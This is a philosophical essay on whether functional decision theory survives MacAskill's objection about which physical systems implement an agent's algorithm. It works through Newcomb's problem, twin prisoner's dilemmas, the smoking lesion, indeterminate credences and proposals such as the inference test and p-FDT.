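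The reply also works when the simulation's labels are reversed. Suppose it prints "two-box" whenever Fiona would take one box, and the predictor, who knows this, fills box B when he reads "two-box". One person may say that the machine runs Fiona's algorithm in an odd notation, and another that it runs the opposite algorithm. They will still agree that box B is full if she is a one-boxer and empty if she isn't, because relabelling the output doesn't change how the money depends on her choice.

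MacAskill anticipated something like the deflationary reading when he said in his parenthesis that the problem would affect any account of subjunctive dependence. He gave no separate argument there, and relabelling alone doesn't provide one. "What would vary with my choice" is incomplete until the agent says what kind of variation she means. If she means causal variation, the contents of box B don't vary. If she means correlation, the lesion varies too, and FDT risks becoming evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares connect the simulation to her output *because it computes her function*. If an agent drops this reason but keeps the arrow, she needs another reason for the arrow.

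According to Levinstein and Soares, the entry in the appointment book depends on the agent's decision if she thinks the book is reliable. But the predictor who checks eye colour is also reliable, and in that case they deny the dependence. The agent can distinguish the two cases only if she has some view about why the predictions come true. In Vaniver's version, the difference is whether the predictor uses features that she controls by deciding, or features such as her nationality that she doesn't control. This sorts the easy cases well, but it assumes that she already knows which correlated features she controls by deciding, and causal decision theorists and FDT's defenders disagree about that in Newcomb's problem.

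The commenter who proposed isomorphism said he chose his interpretations of the machines because they were "the ones relevant to the problem at hand". An agent and her simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, which don't matter. But MacAskill's economy is relevant to Fiona's payoff too, so relevance can't be the only test.

Schmied (2026), a recent defender of the theory, denies that it can avoid such commitments. Introducing the sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the practical recommendations of this family of theories arise more naturally from a mundane framework he calls commitment theory. He holds that the full vision "does not make sense without metaphysical commitments", and argues that the required metaphysics is true. His defence conflicts with both the constitutive and the deflationary readings, which are appealing because they seem to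 need no metaphysics. If the commitments he has in mind include a fact about which systems run an algorithm, only the epistemic reading is left. But if commitment theory yields all the practical recommendations, someone who cares only about those has less reason to accept the metaphysics.

### Believing what nothing makes true or false

The options so far have been that there is a fact to be uncertain about or that credences have no use at all. Field's paper offers a third option, a degree of belief suited to statements that may have no determinate truth value.

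One of his examples, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, resembles the calculators. An isolated community of English speakers develops the theory of complex numbers, but writes / and \\ for the two square roots of −1, where we write *i* and −*i*. Replacing *i* by −*i* throughout a mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true, so nothing about how they do mathematics could favour one translation over the other. Field concludes that there is no right answer about which of their symbols means *i*. This is a stronger case than MacAskill's, because a visitor to the land of the foreign calculators could find out what the minus sign means there by watching people use it, but could not find out which root / stands for in the same way.

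We can still say that / is either *i* or −*i*, since −1 has no other square roots. An ordinary Bayesian who is certain of this must divide her confidence between the two, perhaps equally. On Field's proposal she should give each of them a degree of belief of 0, while giving 1 to the statement that one or the other holds. In his notation, *D* means "it is determinate that", and *P* is an ordinary probability function, which he treats as a mathematical convenience. The agent's actual degree of belief *Q* in a statement *A* is:

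$$Q(A)=P(DA)$$

Let *q*₀ be the probability that *A* is indeterminate. The probabilities that *A* is determinately true, determinately false and indeterminate add up to 1, so:

$$Q(A)+Q(\text{not-}A)=1-q_0$$

If the agent is certain that *A* is determinate, *q*₀ is 0 and her degrees of belief, on Field's account, behave like ordinary probabilities. The more confident she is that *A* is indeterminate, the further the sum of her degrees of belief in *A* and not-*A* falls below 1. Her degree of belief in "*A* or not-*A*" stays at 1, because that sentence is a truth of logic and therefore determinately true.

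This lets Fiona distinguish uncertainty from indeterminacy, which she couldn't do with a single number *q*. If she has credence 0.5 that the predictor is simulating her rather than checking her eyes, she has a reason to investigate. If she has inspected everything and concludes that it is indeterminate whether the prediction depends on her function, her credence that it does and her credence that it doesn't should both be 0, and she has no reason to pay anyone to investigate further. She can also partly believe MacAskill's view, by giving *q*₀ a value between 0 and 1.

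### Two admissible interpretations of one simulation

Field doesn't say how to choose on the basis of such beliefs, and applying them to Newcomb's problem shows that the usual method needs replacing. Suppose that two interpretations of the simulation survive every reasonable restriction. On one, it computes Fiona's function. On the other, it computes some other function, and its agreement with her is a mere correlation. For the second case, suppose that she thinks box B is as likely to be full as empty whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are:

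| | Simulation computes her function | Simulation computes another function |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Better act | One-box | Two-box |

If she is certain that the matter is indeterminate, her degree of belief in each column's heading is 0. Weighting each payoff by her degree of belief and adding up then gives both acts a value of 0. But she could also reason that two-boxing brings her the $1,000 in box A on either interpretation. Since she is certain that one or the other holds, she should count that money in full, which makes two-boxing better by $1,000. The two methods always agree under ordinary probabilities but can disagree under Field's degrees of belief.

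The difficulty lessens if she isn't completely convinced by MacAskill. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.95 to the matter being indeterminate, 0.04 to a determinate dependence and 0.01 to a determinate lack of one. One-boxing gains $39,200 from the chance of a determinate dependence and costs either $50 or $1,000, depending on which method she uses, so she takes one box either way. With a million dollars at stake, a probability of determinate dependence above 0.001 is always enough for one-boxing.

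J. Robert G. Williams has worked out rules for an agent who is convinced that "the facts run out". *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) starts from a fictional machine called the Cabinet. Alpha enters it, Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Before going in, Alpha can invest $100, and Omega will then receive thousands. Alpha cares only about himself. If he is Omega, investing is worth 100 units of utility to him and keeping his money is worth 10. If he isn't, investing is worth −100 and keeping the money −90. If he had a 50% chance of survival, he could average the payoffs and would invest, since 0 is better than −40. But the machine gives him no such chance to use in an average.

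Williams represents the agent's state of mind by a set of ordinary credences, one for each sharpening, or admissible way of making the indeterminate statements precise. On one sharpening, Alpha is certain that he is Omega, and on another he is certain that he isn't. Likewise, on one sharpening Fiona's credences would include the dependence, and on another they would exclude it. Williams considers two main rules for acting on such a set. Under Caprice, a rule he takes from Brian Weatherson, an act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Fiona may take one box or both. Under Randomize, she must choose at random, giving each act a chance equal to the share of sharpenings that recommend it. With two sharpenings of equal weight, she would one-box half the time.

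Randomize does not take into account how much is at stake. It gives each interpretation equal influence on her choice, although two-boxing costs her $979,000 on one and gains her $1,000 on the other. An agent with an ordinary credence of 0.5 in the dependence would always one-box, with an expected advantage of $489,000. Alpha could behave like this agent, investing whenever the reward was above some threshold. Williams thinks this pattern is best understood as requiring statements to have degrees of truth in a non-classical logic, which he expects many philosophers to reject. A defender of FDT who accepted degrees of truth could keep the earlier formula and read *q* as the degree to which the dependence holds.

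Another rule, which Williams attributes to the philosopher Isaac Levi, is to choose the permissible act with the best worst case. Given the table, Fiona would one-box, because the least she could expect is $500,000, compared with $11,000 if she took both. But the $500,000 depends on her giving box B an even chance of being full on the second interpretation. If she had been nearly certain all along that she would two-box, she would put that chance at about 1%. The worst cases would then be $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she would take both. This probability cancelled out in the earlier formula, but under this rule it can determine her choice, and it depends on what she expects herself to do.

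Williams's theory is also difficult to apply to Newcomb's problem. His argument for choosing randomly in the Cabinet case assumes that personal identity is what matters in survival. Someone who always invested for Omega's benefit would in effect be treating indeterminate survival as survival, and someone who never did would be treating it as death. A defender of FDT could argue similarly that someone who always one-boxes treats indeterminate dependence as dependence, and someone who never does treats it as independence. But Williams warns that indeterminacy may call for different attitudes in different subjects. Newcomb's problem also needs a predictor who is usually right. If Fiona chose truly at random between two equally weighted interpretations, a predictor who was 99% accurate about other people would do no better than chance with her.

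The share of sharpenings is also hard to determine. The example stipulated two interpretations, but if every mapping from the simulation's physical states to a computation were admissible, very few would make it compute Fiona's function, and following Randomize might mean two-boxing almost every time. Williams notes that with infinitely many sharpenings, the theory needs a measure to weight each group of them. Someone would have to supply that measure for implementation mappings.

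Williams's treatment of sequences of choices is more useful to the model-relative reply. Suppose that Fiona takes only box B and, before she opens it, the host offers her box A for $500. The predictor has based his prediction on what she will finally take. On the interpretation without the dependence, accepting gains her $500. But if she one-boxed on the interpretation with the dependence and now accepts on the one without it, she ends up with both boxes and $500 less than if she had taken both at the start, which is a worse outcome on either interpretation. To avoid such losses, Williams has the agent discard every interpretation on which her earlier act was wrong. Fiona one-boxed on the interpretation that the simulation computed her function, so she must keep that interpretation and decline the offer.

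Williams describes two ways of understanding this. The agent may remain uncertain and only keep track of her past acts so that her acts don't conflict. Or she may make up her mind when forced to act, though on an arbitrary basis. Williams calls this second view "mind-making" and thinks it suits cases that the law leaves unsettled. It is very close to the restricted constitutive reading, since her judgement settles which admissible interpretation holds for her and binds her afterwards.

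None of these rules is secure enough for a defender of FDT to simply adopt. Adam Elga pointed out that Alpha should be glad to accept a few dollars for postponing his decision by five minutes. But Alpha knows that he will choose at random later, so on each sharpening, postponing looks worse than immediately doing what that sharpening recommends. Where identity holds, for example, postponing is worth 56 to him and investing immediately is worth 100. Williams agrees that Alpha should postpone and looks for ways to amend his own rule. Moss objects to Williams's theory more broadly in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, arguing that no norm of rationality is essentially about how an agent's states at different times fit together. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, a later paper on moral choice, Williams says it is too early to tell which approach will be vindicated.

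## Finding one's instances by what one can infer

Fiona needs a rule for acting on indeterminate beliefs only if her decision depends on whether the simulation "really" computes her function. She can instead ask what she could infer about the simulation by assuming that she will take one box. A commenter proposed this inference test in reply to the June 2026 essay that revived MacAskill's objection. Under the test, a system counts as an instance of an agent's decision function if the agent can infer what the system does by assuming that the function outputs a particular act.

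She has to make the assumption once for each act. If she can infer that the simulation prints "one-box" from assuming "one-box", and that it prints "two-box" from assuming "two-box", her graph should have an arrow from her output to the simulation. She is equally sure of tomorrow's sunrise on either assumption, so the sunrise gets no arrow. Unlike the constitutive reading, this test doesn't let her add an arrow just by deciding to. For example, a blue-eyed agent who knows that the predictor looks only at eye colour can't infer the colour of her eyes from an assumption about what her function outputs.

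The commenter denied relying on statistical correlation, so "infer" must mean working something out from how the system operates. If noticing a correlation were enough, a smoker could infer that she has the lesion, and FDT would be hard to distinguish from EDT.

### A twin in another programming language

The commenter's example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent in a red room and her twin in a blue room. Her program is in C, a common programming language. His is in an invented language called c, which is the same except that capital and small letters swap roles, so where her program has "if", his has "IF". Anyone who compared the two programs letter by letter would find that they never match. The agent can still work out what he will do:

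1. Suppose that her program outputs "cooperate" when its input is "I am in a red room and my twin is in a blue room". Some sequence of steps, called a trace, leads from that input to that output.
2. Swap "red" and "blue" everywhere in the trace. The result is still a legal run of the program, so the program also outputs "cooperate" when its input is "I am in a blue room and my twin is in a red room".
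3. Translating a program from C into c never changes its behaviour. The twin's program is a translation of hers, so it also outputs "cooperate" on that input.
4. That input describes the twin's situation, so he cooperates.

By the same steps, if she defects, he defects. She therefore gets $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so she cooperates.

She never writes out the trace, because her reasoning is part of the run it records, and a trace containing a full copy of itself would have to be longer than itself. She relies only on facts that hold for every trace of her program, and she has to check them. The second step fails if the program contains a rule such as "in a red room, defect". It could also fail if the program sorts words alphabetically, because "blue" comes before "red" and the swap would reverse their order. The third step rests on a theorem about the two languages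 that someone could prove once for all programs. None of the steps depends on whether the programs are "really" the same algorithm, or on how often the twins have agreed before.

MacAskill could object that the argument assumes the twin's computer runs the c program stored in it, which is itself a claim about implementation. But the agent needs only to predict that this machine, with this program loaded, will press the cooperate button if the rules of c lead to "cooperate". People who disagree about the metaphysics of computation could still agree on that prediction, and they could test similar predictions on other programs.

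Some formal decision theories already use a version of this test. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski mentions modal UDT, a simplified mathematical model of an agent in the same family as FDT. The agent is deterministic and will take only one act, but it can compare several possible worlds, which it derives from what it can prove. A well-known difficulty with this method is that an agent that can prove it won't take an act can then prove anything about what would follow if it did.

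### What the minus sign changes

Suppose that one of Yudkowsky's two distant calculators is in Mongolia and the other, on Neptune, is MacAskill's foreign model. If an onlooker who hasn't done the multiplication assumes that the Mongolian calculator will show 669186, he can infer that the one on Neptune will show −669186. If he assumes 669168, he can infer −669168.

Whether the minus sign means "negative" on Neptune doesn't affect this inference. The sign changes how the onlooker translates one screen into the other, but not how much he can infer about the second from the first. The test doesn't require a fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator runs, and MacAskill may be right that there is none.

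The same holds for the predictor's simulation. On MacAskill's second reading, the simulation computes some other function, and its output is only correlated with Fiona's. But on either reading, if she knows its circuits, she can assume an output of her own and derive what the simulation will print. Someone who insists that only a shared algorithm creates a dependence will not accept this. The test does not argue against that view but uses a different criterion.

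The commenter who compared "two-box" with "deux boîtes" in the thread under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* used the problem at hand to settle the interpretation. In Newcomb's problem, we would interpret the simulation's printout according to how the predictor uses it to fill the box. Relevance to the problem alone couldn't exclude MacAskill's economy, so the inference test also requires that Fiona be able to learn something about the system from an assumption about herself.

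### When the US economy is an instance

Suppose the economic process is a share index, which will close up or down tomorrow. Under one mapping, a rise means "one-box" and a fall means "two-box", and another mapping reverses these. After Fiona has chosen and the market has closed, anybody can pick the mapping on which the index "computed" her choice. Beforehand, she has no reason to prefer either mapping. If she assumes she will one-box, the first mapping implies a rise and the second a fall, so she learns nothing about the index, and her model contains no dependence between it and her choice.

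The warming rock that "computed" 0101 fails for the same reason. We could label its temperatures only because we already knew both the temperatures and the sequence we wanted. To label the next temperature, we would have to work out the next digit ourselves, so the rock would contribute nothing.

MacAskill's example, though, involves a process that just happens to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, and in some cases a person might be able to write down the mapping between them in advance rather than make it up afterwards. Suppose a pension fund's trading program, written by people who have never heard of Fiona, matches her decision function line for line, with "buy" for "one-box" and "sell" for "two-box". She has read both programs and knows that tomorrow the fund's program will receive an input equivalent to hers. By assuming that she will one-box, she can infer that the fund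 will buy.

On the inference test, then, the fund is an instance of her function, and a defender of FDT should accept the result. The fund is an accidental twin, but two calculators built by inventors who never met still agree on every sum, and the argument about the red and blue rooms did not depend on how the twin came about. If the fund's purchase would cost Fiona $2,000,000, she should take both boxes, because the loss exceeds the $979,000 she expects to gain from one-boxing. MacAskill calls such effects "clearly irrelevant to the choice at hand". A causal decision theorist would agree with him, but would also say that the twin's choice is irrelevant to hers.

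Mappings she only suspects cause more trouble. If she thinks the index is equally likely to follow her choice or do the opposite, the two possibilities cancel out. But if she thinks one is more likely by one part in ten thousand, and she values a rise at $10 billion, that adds $1,000,000 to one side of the comparison, enough to outweigh the predictor's boxes. The test excludes mappings that predict nothing, but a bad hunch about a mapping that would predict something can still mislead her.

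### Pragmatic functional decision theory

In July 2026 a decision theorist who wanted to avoid MacAskill's objection proposed a "pragmatic" FDT, or p-FDT. It drops both the question of whether two algorithms are the same and the theory of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. It puts in their place isomorphisms that an agent can actually construct and check. Let *f* be the agent's decision function and *g* the function of some other system. They are isomorphic if an invertible translation φ, which relabels inputs and outputs, turns one into the other:

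$$g=\phi\circ f\circ\phi^{-1}$$

Reading from the right, the agent translates an input of *g* into her own terms, applies *f* to it, and translates the result back. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and adds or removes a minus sign in the answers. The translation can also be partial. Two calculators can be isomorphic for addition even if only one has a square-root key.

A p-FDT agent uses the act that CDT recommends and its expected payoff as her baseline. She then looks for isomorphisms between her decision process and other parts of the world, and gives each a probability *p* of being real. For each, she finds her best choice assuming that, with probability *p*, the other system's output changes with hers, and that otherwise the world behaves as a CDT agent would expect. An isomorphism is exploitable if this choice has a higher expected payoff than the baseline.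 She acts on the most profitable exploitable isomorphism she finds, or does what CDT recommends if she finds none.

Taken literally, this procedure has a flaw. Suppose Fiona is 90% sure of the isomorphism and, because she expects to one-box, 99% sure that box B is full. Her baseline is to take both boxes, for an expected $991,000. One-boxing is worth $990,000 whether or not the isomorphism is real, so she takes both. The baseline is too high because it ignores how two-boxing would affect the prediction if the isomorphism were real. If she evaluates both acts under the same uncertainty, as in the earlier formula with *q*, two-boxing is worth only $109,000. This correction doesn't change the rest of the proposal.

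The proposal is more specific than earlier versions of FDT about how an agent finds predictors, and most of its methods come from ordinary engineering. An exact copy or a faithful simulation hardly needs checking. Identical code on two machines computes the same function unless something interferes, such as a hardware fault or a number too large for one machine's memory. Programs with different code can still agree on every input, as two sorting methods do. When the agent can't look inside a system, she tests it on many inputs, looking for one where it behaves differently from her. Two negotiators from the same culture may be isomorphic only in how they respond to a low offer, which is enough for some decisions.

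She would also investigate any predictor who claimed a good record, using randomised trials if possible. An experimenter could persuade a randomly chosen half of a group to become one-boxers before the predictor examined anyone. A predictor who simulated people would notice the change, but one who relied on a gene for two-boxing would not. The p-FDT agent two-boxes against the gene reader, because she can construct the isomorphism only if she sees the gene vary with people's decisions.

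MacAskill had also objected that FDT makes the right act depend on tiny physical differences. If someone gradually turned a crude mechanism into a full predictor, FDT would at some point switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. p-FDT keeps this implication and adds a further switch. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality and one box if the predictor simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, her best policy is to one-box there and two-box outside. The switches are less strange than they sound, because *p* can rise smoothly while the better act changes at a threshold, just as a gradual price change can alter which of two products is cheaper.

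Under this proposal, the facts of a problem don't fix one right answer for every agent. It accepts that agents who are better or worse at finding isomorphisms will legitimately decide differently. The agent can't assume that she will find every isomorphism that exists, because someone could construct one that exists only if she fails to find it. A predictor who rewarded her second-best choice would also defeat her. A more serious problem is that the restriction to exploitable isomorphisms selects them by whether the agent can profit from them as well as by whether they exist. The author uses this restriction to dismiss isomorphisms between a brain and the economy, since nobody has suggested one that anyone could exploit. But the pension fund example shows that a dependence can matter because it costs the agent money, and a search for gains could miss it.

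### Searching a universe for one's own program

A more ambitious theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, builds the search for instances into the way an agent forms beliefs. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who developed it with Alexander Appel, explained its motivation in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of Filan's podcast. Standard models of AI draw a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, and the agent's hypotheses concern what it will observe. Kosoy thinks that this makes absurd hypotheses look reasonable. If somebody throws a towel over the AI's camera, the AI might suppose that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, since that event is very simple to describe in terms of its observations. A physicist would reject the idea because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

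Kosoy therefore wants hypotheses that describe the universe without reference to any observer. To connect such a description with what it sees, the agent, which knows its own source code, searches the described universe for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If the described universe doesn't contain the agent, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

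In the formal theory, a single hypothesis covers both physical states and the outputs of programs, so it can represent a screen as showing whatever a certain program outputs. A rule then determines from the hypothesis which programs run in a given world. Roughly, a program runs in a world if a different output would have required a different physical state. The rock doesn't run the circuit that produces 0101, because the rock would have warmed the same way whatever that circuit produced. This is close to the inference test, but here the inference goes from the physical state to the program's output.

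This strengthens the model-relative reply. Which programs run depends on the agent's hypothesis, but the agent can't choose its hypothesis freely. It should prefer simple hypotheses and lose confidence in any that locate its code somewhere with inputs unlike those it receives. Comparing inputs mostly tests the agent's beliefs about its own location. The agent doesn't observe the inputs to a distant simulation, so its belief that its code runs there too depends on simplicity. Laws of physics that made the same circuit run the program here but not there would be needlessly complicated.

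Kosoy doesn't think that Newcomb's problem requires infra-Bayesian physicalism. The underlying theory, infra-Bayesianism, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and has the agent maximise its expected payoff in the worst case. It suits problems with predictors because an agent can't fully simulate something that is simulating it, so none of the agent's complete hypotheses will be exactly right. Kosoy says that an infra-Bayesian agent already behaves more or less as FDT recommends in such problems. Filan asked whether physicalism would help when another player has the agent's source code and reasons about it without running it. Kosoy saw a connection but doubted that it was very important. She expects physicalism to matter more for bargaining between agents in different universes, who have no causal contact.

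### Known outputs, near-copies and unequal reasoners

The commenter who proposed the inference test admitted that it works only for programs whose outputs are hard enough to work out. Someone who has added 6288 and 1048 learns nothing about one calculator's display by making assumptions about the other's. This doesn't matter much for calculators, since an onlooker can ask about a sum he hasn't done. It usually doesn't matter for decisions either, because an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what she will do.

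An agent may be unable to find an instance by inference if she already knows what the other system has done. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, Fiona can see a million dollars in box B, so assuming that she will two-box no longer lets her infer that the box is empty. FDT still recommends one-boxing, so she has to make the inference using only what she knew before she looked. The FDT formula allows for this because it has her set the output of her function for an agent who sees a full box.

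An agent can also learn the prediction by computing it. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, she has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire calculation before she chooses. Once she knows the result, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she takes both boxes. A predictor who foresaw this by general reasoning about her would have left box B empty, so she gets $1,000. Demski acknowledges that simplified formal theories resembling FDT fail on problems of this kind.

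Near-copies cause problems even when nobody knows any outputs. A commenter on the blog post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that solving the problem of impossible suppositions would still leave only "Self-FDT", under which an agent could reliably cooperate only with exact copies of herself, down to the source code. To cooperate with other agents, she would need a way to tell, preferably for each decision separately, whether they were similar enough to her for cooperation to be right. Game theorists who study programs that can read each other's code have made some progress on this. Their first programs cooperated only with identical code, but later ones can cooperate with programs that differ from them.

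If one line of the twin's program differs from the agent's, whether she can still prove that he will match her depends on what the line does. If the program reaches it only in games with three or more players, the proof still works. If it affects how he weighs her payoff against his, the proof fails, and she must find another way to estimate the probability that he will match her. In Demski's example of a much weaker connection, a predictor goes by whether people are Scottish, and 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that helps to explain why the agent, who is also Scottish, two-boxes. If she supposes that she one-boxes, she should perhaps suppose that those Scots do too, but a change in a tenth of Scots may not be enough to alter the prediction.

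Mistakes about near-copies can lead to bad choices. The same commenter imagines a very intelligent person playing a prisoner's dilemma against a machine that has cooperated with several FDT agents. The person correctly works out that an FDT agent would cooperate here, and so cooperates. But the machine has calculated that this person will cooperate whatever it does, so it defects. The person reasoned from what an FDT agent's choice would imply about the machine, but their own choice implied nothing about it.

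Two agents may also find different instances in the same world because one reasons better. Suppose that Ada and Bo each face a twin whose program looks nothing like their own but always gives the same output. Ada can prove the equivalence, so she cooperates. Bo can't, and if he has no other evidence for it, he defects. This needn't make what counts as an instance arbitrary, since the two programs either agree on every input or they don't. Bo has missed a fact, and knowing it would have earned him $999,000. He might also have learned it from experience. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to realise that the two run on separate computers. He adds that methods designed to detect causes would produce such a result only by an unprincipled accident.

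More reasoning power doesn't always reveal more instances. Bo can't see the connection between his choice and his twin's, but Ada can. A third agent, powerful enough to compute the twin's choice before making her own, could infer nothing more about it from her own choice. By the inference test she would have no instance in the other room, even though the machine there is the same one that Ada faced.

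## Whether the reply turns functional into evidential decision theory

Ada can prove that her twin's program always gives the same output as hers, so if she supposes that she will cooperate, she can infer that he will too. A smoker who supposes that she will smoke also gets evidence that she has the lesion, because smokers are more likely to have it. A defender of the model-relative reply wants an arrow from Ada's output to her twin's choice but not from the smoker's output to her lesion. If the agent's own model determines what depends on her output, something in that model has to distinguish a twin from a lesion.

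The defender might use "the prediction depends on my output" to mean only that a prediction of "one-box" is likelier given that her function outputs "one-box". She can read that off her probabilities without asking which systems run her algorithm, so she avoids MacAskill's objection. But the lesion is also likelier given that her function outputs "smoke", and an agent who therefore treats the lesion as depending on her output effectively follows EDT. If the phrase means more than this difference in probability, her model must represent some further relation, which the model-relative reply leaves unspecified.

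Formally, the dilemma concerns a single "do". Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent maximise the expression on the left, whereas on the conditional reading she maximises the one on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}\left(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{output}=a)\right)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left(V\mid \text{output}=a\right)$$

Without the "do" operator, the agent treats the output as evidence and updates her beliefs about everything correlated with it, including its causes. Her dependence graph then has no effect on the result.

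The conditional reading still differs from ordinary EDT because an ordinary EDT agent updates on what she sees before she evaluates her acts. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and she can see the million, taking both is no longer evidence that box B is empty, so she takes both. On the conditional reading, the agent is updateless, so she evaluates each output as she would have before seeing anything. Someone whose function outputs "one-box" on seeing a full box will probably get to see one, so she takes one box. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* concludes that the conditional reading turns FDT into "updateless EDT". FDT and updateless EDT agree about Newcomb's problem, the twin and the transparent boxes, but disagree about things that correlate with the agent's output without depending on it.

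### The gene, the lesion and the mechanism

In the essay's case of the predictor who goes by a gene for two-boxing, suppose that half of all people carry the gene, that 99% of carriers take both boxes, and that 99% of other people take one. On the conditional reading, an agent who supposes that her function outputs "one-box" becomes 99% confident that she lacks the gene. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as with a predictor who simulates her. On the intended theory, her output has no bearing on her genes. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so she takes both boxes.

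The smoking lesion works the same way. On Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, cancer costs $1,000,000 and strikes 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of others. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. An agent on the conditional reading puts her chance of cancer at 79.4% if she smokes and 20.6% if she doesn't. Abstaining looks $587,000 better, so she doesn't smoke. An FDT agent of the intended kind assigns the same probability of cancer to both acts, whatever it is, and smokes for the extra $1,000.

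If the conditional reading covers only correlations with other algorithms, she may smoke, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. But the essay adds a mechanism that detects the lesion, harms the people who have it, and strengthens their urge to smoke. That mechanism is an algorithm, so the narrowed reading again tells her not to smoke. The intended theory still recommends smoking, because the mechanism responds to the lesion and would do the same whatever her function's output. The narrowed reading also fails in the gene case, since a predictor who looks up a gene and fills a box accordingly is following an algorithm too.

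| Case | Conditional reading | Conditional reading, other algorithms only | FDT as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads a gene | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
| Smoking lesion | Don't smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Mechanism detects the lesion | Don't smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |

The inference test, based on what an agent can infer from an assumption about her own output, doesn't obviously handle the mechanism either. An agent who knows exactly how the mechanism works can reason from "I will smoke" to "I probably have the urge" and then to "the mechanism probably found the lesion".

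Critics of FDT sometimes disagree about which verdicts it is meant to give. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a process that, like the lesion, gives people a tendency to one-box and also puts money in box B. He takes FDT to recommend two-boxing in this case. He then adds an agent who sees from the process that it will make someone a one-boxer, and who puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that a defender of FDT would now recommend one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that adding the agent should matter so much. This agent resembles the predictor who reads the gene, and the 2026 essay says FDT takes both boxes against that predictor.

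The verdict should depend on how the go-between arrives at his prediction. His prediction depends on this person's decision function if he works out how the process will shape her reasoning and where it will end, but not if he only knows that people with the process tend to one-box. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski defends the idea that some problems call for one-boxing under EDT but not under FDT. He expects there to be "evidential Newcomb problems" that aren't "functional Newcomb problems", and thinks FDT's defenders would prefer to two-box in them. Yudkowsky and Soares already recognise the opposite case, that of the transparent boxes. Demski's distinction makes the right-hand column of the table coherent, but it doesn't give an agent a way to fill in that column for a new case.

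### Correlations that survive a change of source code

One defender of FDT tried in 2020 to supply the missing relation. He proposed that a predictor depends on an agent to the extent that he relies on correlations that a designer couldn't break by choosing different source code for her. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, on which two systems must compute the same function, was too narrow. A predictor might watch an agent in other Newcomb-like problems, infer roughly what kind of program she runs, and do much better than chance without ever computing her function. (A commenter replied that the original definition already covers this predictor, because what he observed depends on her decision procedure.)

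The criterion gives the intended verdict in all three cases. If the agent is a robot and her designer installs code that takes one box, the gene, or whatever corresponds to it in a robot, doesn't change, so a predictor who reads it makes the same prediction. The gene and the choice are no longer correlated, and the designer does best to install code that takes both boxes. Installing code that smokes likewise doesn't change the lesion or what the mechanism detects. But a predictor who scans the robot's code and runs it will find the new code, so his prediction will change with her choice.

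Here the model has more than conditional probability. The agent needs beliefs about what would happen if someone had installed different code before the predictor looked, which is an ordinary causal question. The proposer therefore describes FDT as CDT applied to the choice of source code, and would have preferred to call it "meta-causal".

Kocurek reaches a similar position from the philosophy of language. In "If my decision algorithm were to output 'smoke'", the phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular mathematical function, in which case the supposition is impossible unless the function does output that. It can also refer to whichever algorithm the agent would be using, which makes the supposition an ordinary possibility, since she might have used a different one. Kocurek says the second interpretation is arguably enough for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking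 in the lesion case, provided that the agent asks what *would* happen and doesn't merely condition on the supposition. Her algorithm helps explain the prediction, but it doesn't explain a lesion she has had since birth.

Both proposals distinguish causes of the agent's algorithm, such as the lesion, from its effects, such as a simulator's prediction. This works well for predictors, but a twin's choice is neither a cause nor an effect of the agent's algorithm. Suppose that two robots run the same code, which they received from different factories, and that a designer changes the code in one of them. The other robot's behavior doesn't change, so by the source-code criterion their choices don't depend on each other, and each should defect. The criterion also fails to link the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, since rewiring one doesn't change the other's display. Yet Yudkowsky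 and Soares use both examples to explain subjunctive dependence.

To recover cooperation between the twins, the designer has to change the code *in every machine that runs it*, so she needs to know which machines those are. The answer is clear for two robots running identical text, but she faces the original question again with MacAskill's foreign calculator or a simulation in an unfamiliar format. So the criterion resolves the dilemma for predictors who study the agent, but not for twins, copies and accidental matches.

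One commenter objected that people don't choose their source code, although the proposer thinks they can do something similar by acquiring new habits. Another rejected the proposer's slogan that decision theory asks what source code to run, arguing that an agent with a fixed algorithm chooses that algorithm's *outputs*. He imagined a being called Alpha, who rewards only code that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet and punishes code that reaches the same choice in any other way. Alphabetical code would be the most profitable to have, but this commenter thought it would still be irrational.

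### Probabilities for unfinished mathematics

Logical induction, the most developed technical tool in this area, gives the conditional reading. Researchers at MIRI published the method in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and it treats those probabilities as prices in a market where no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. An agent can use it to assign probabilities to the outputs of her own decision function, as Yudkowsky and Soares's formula requires.

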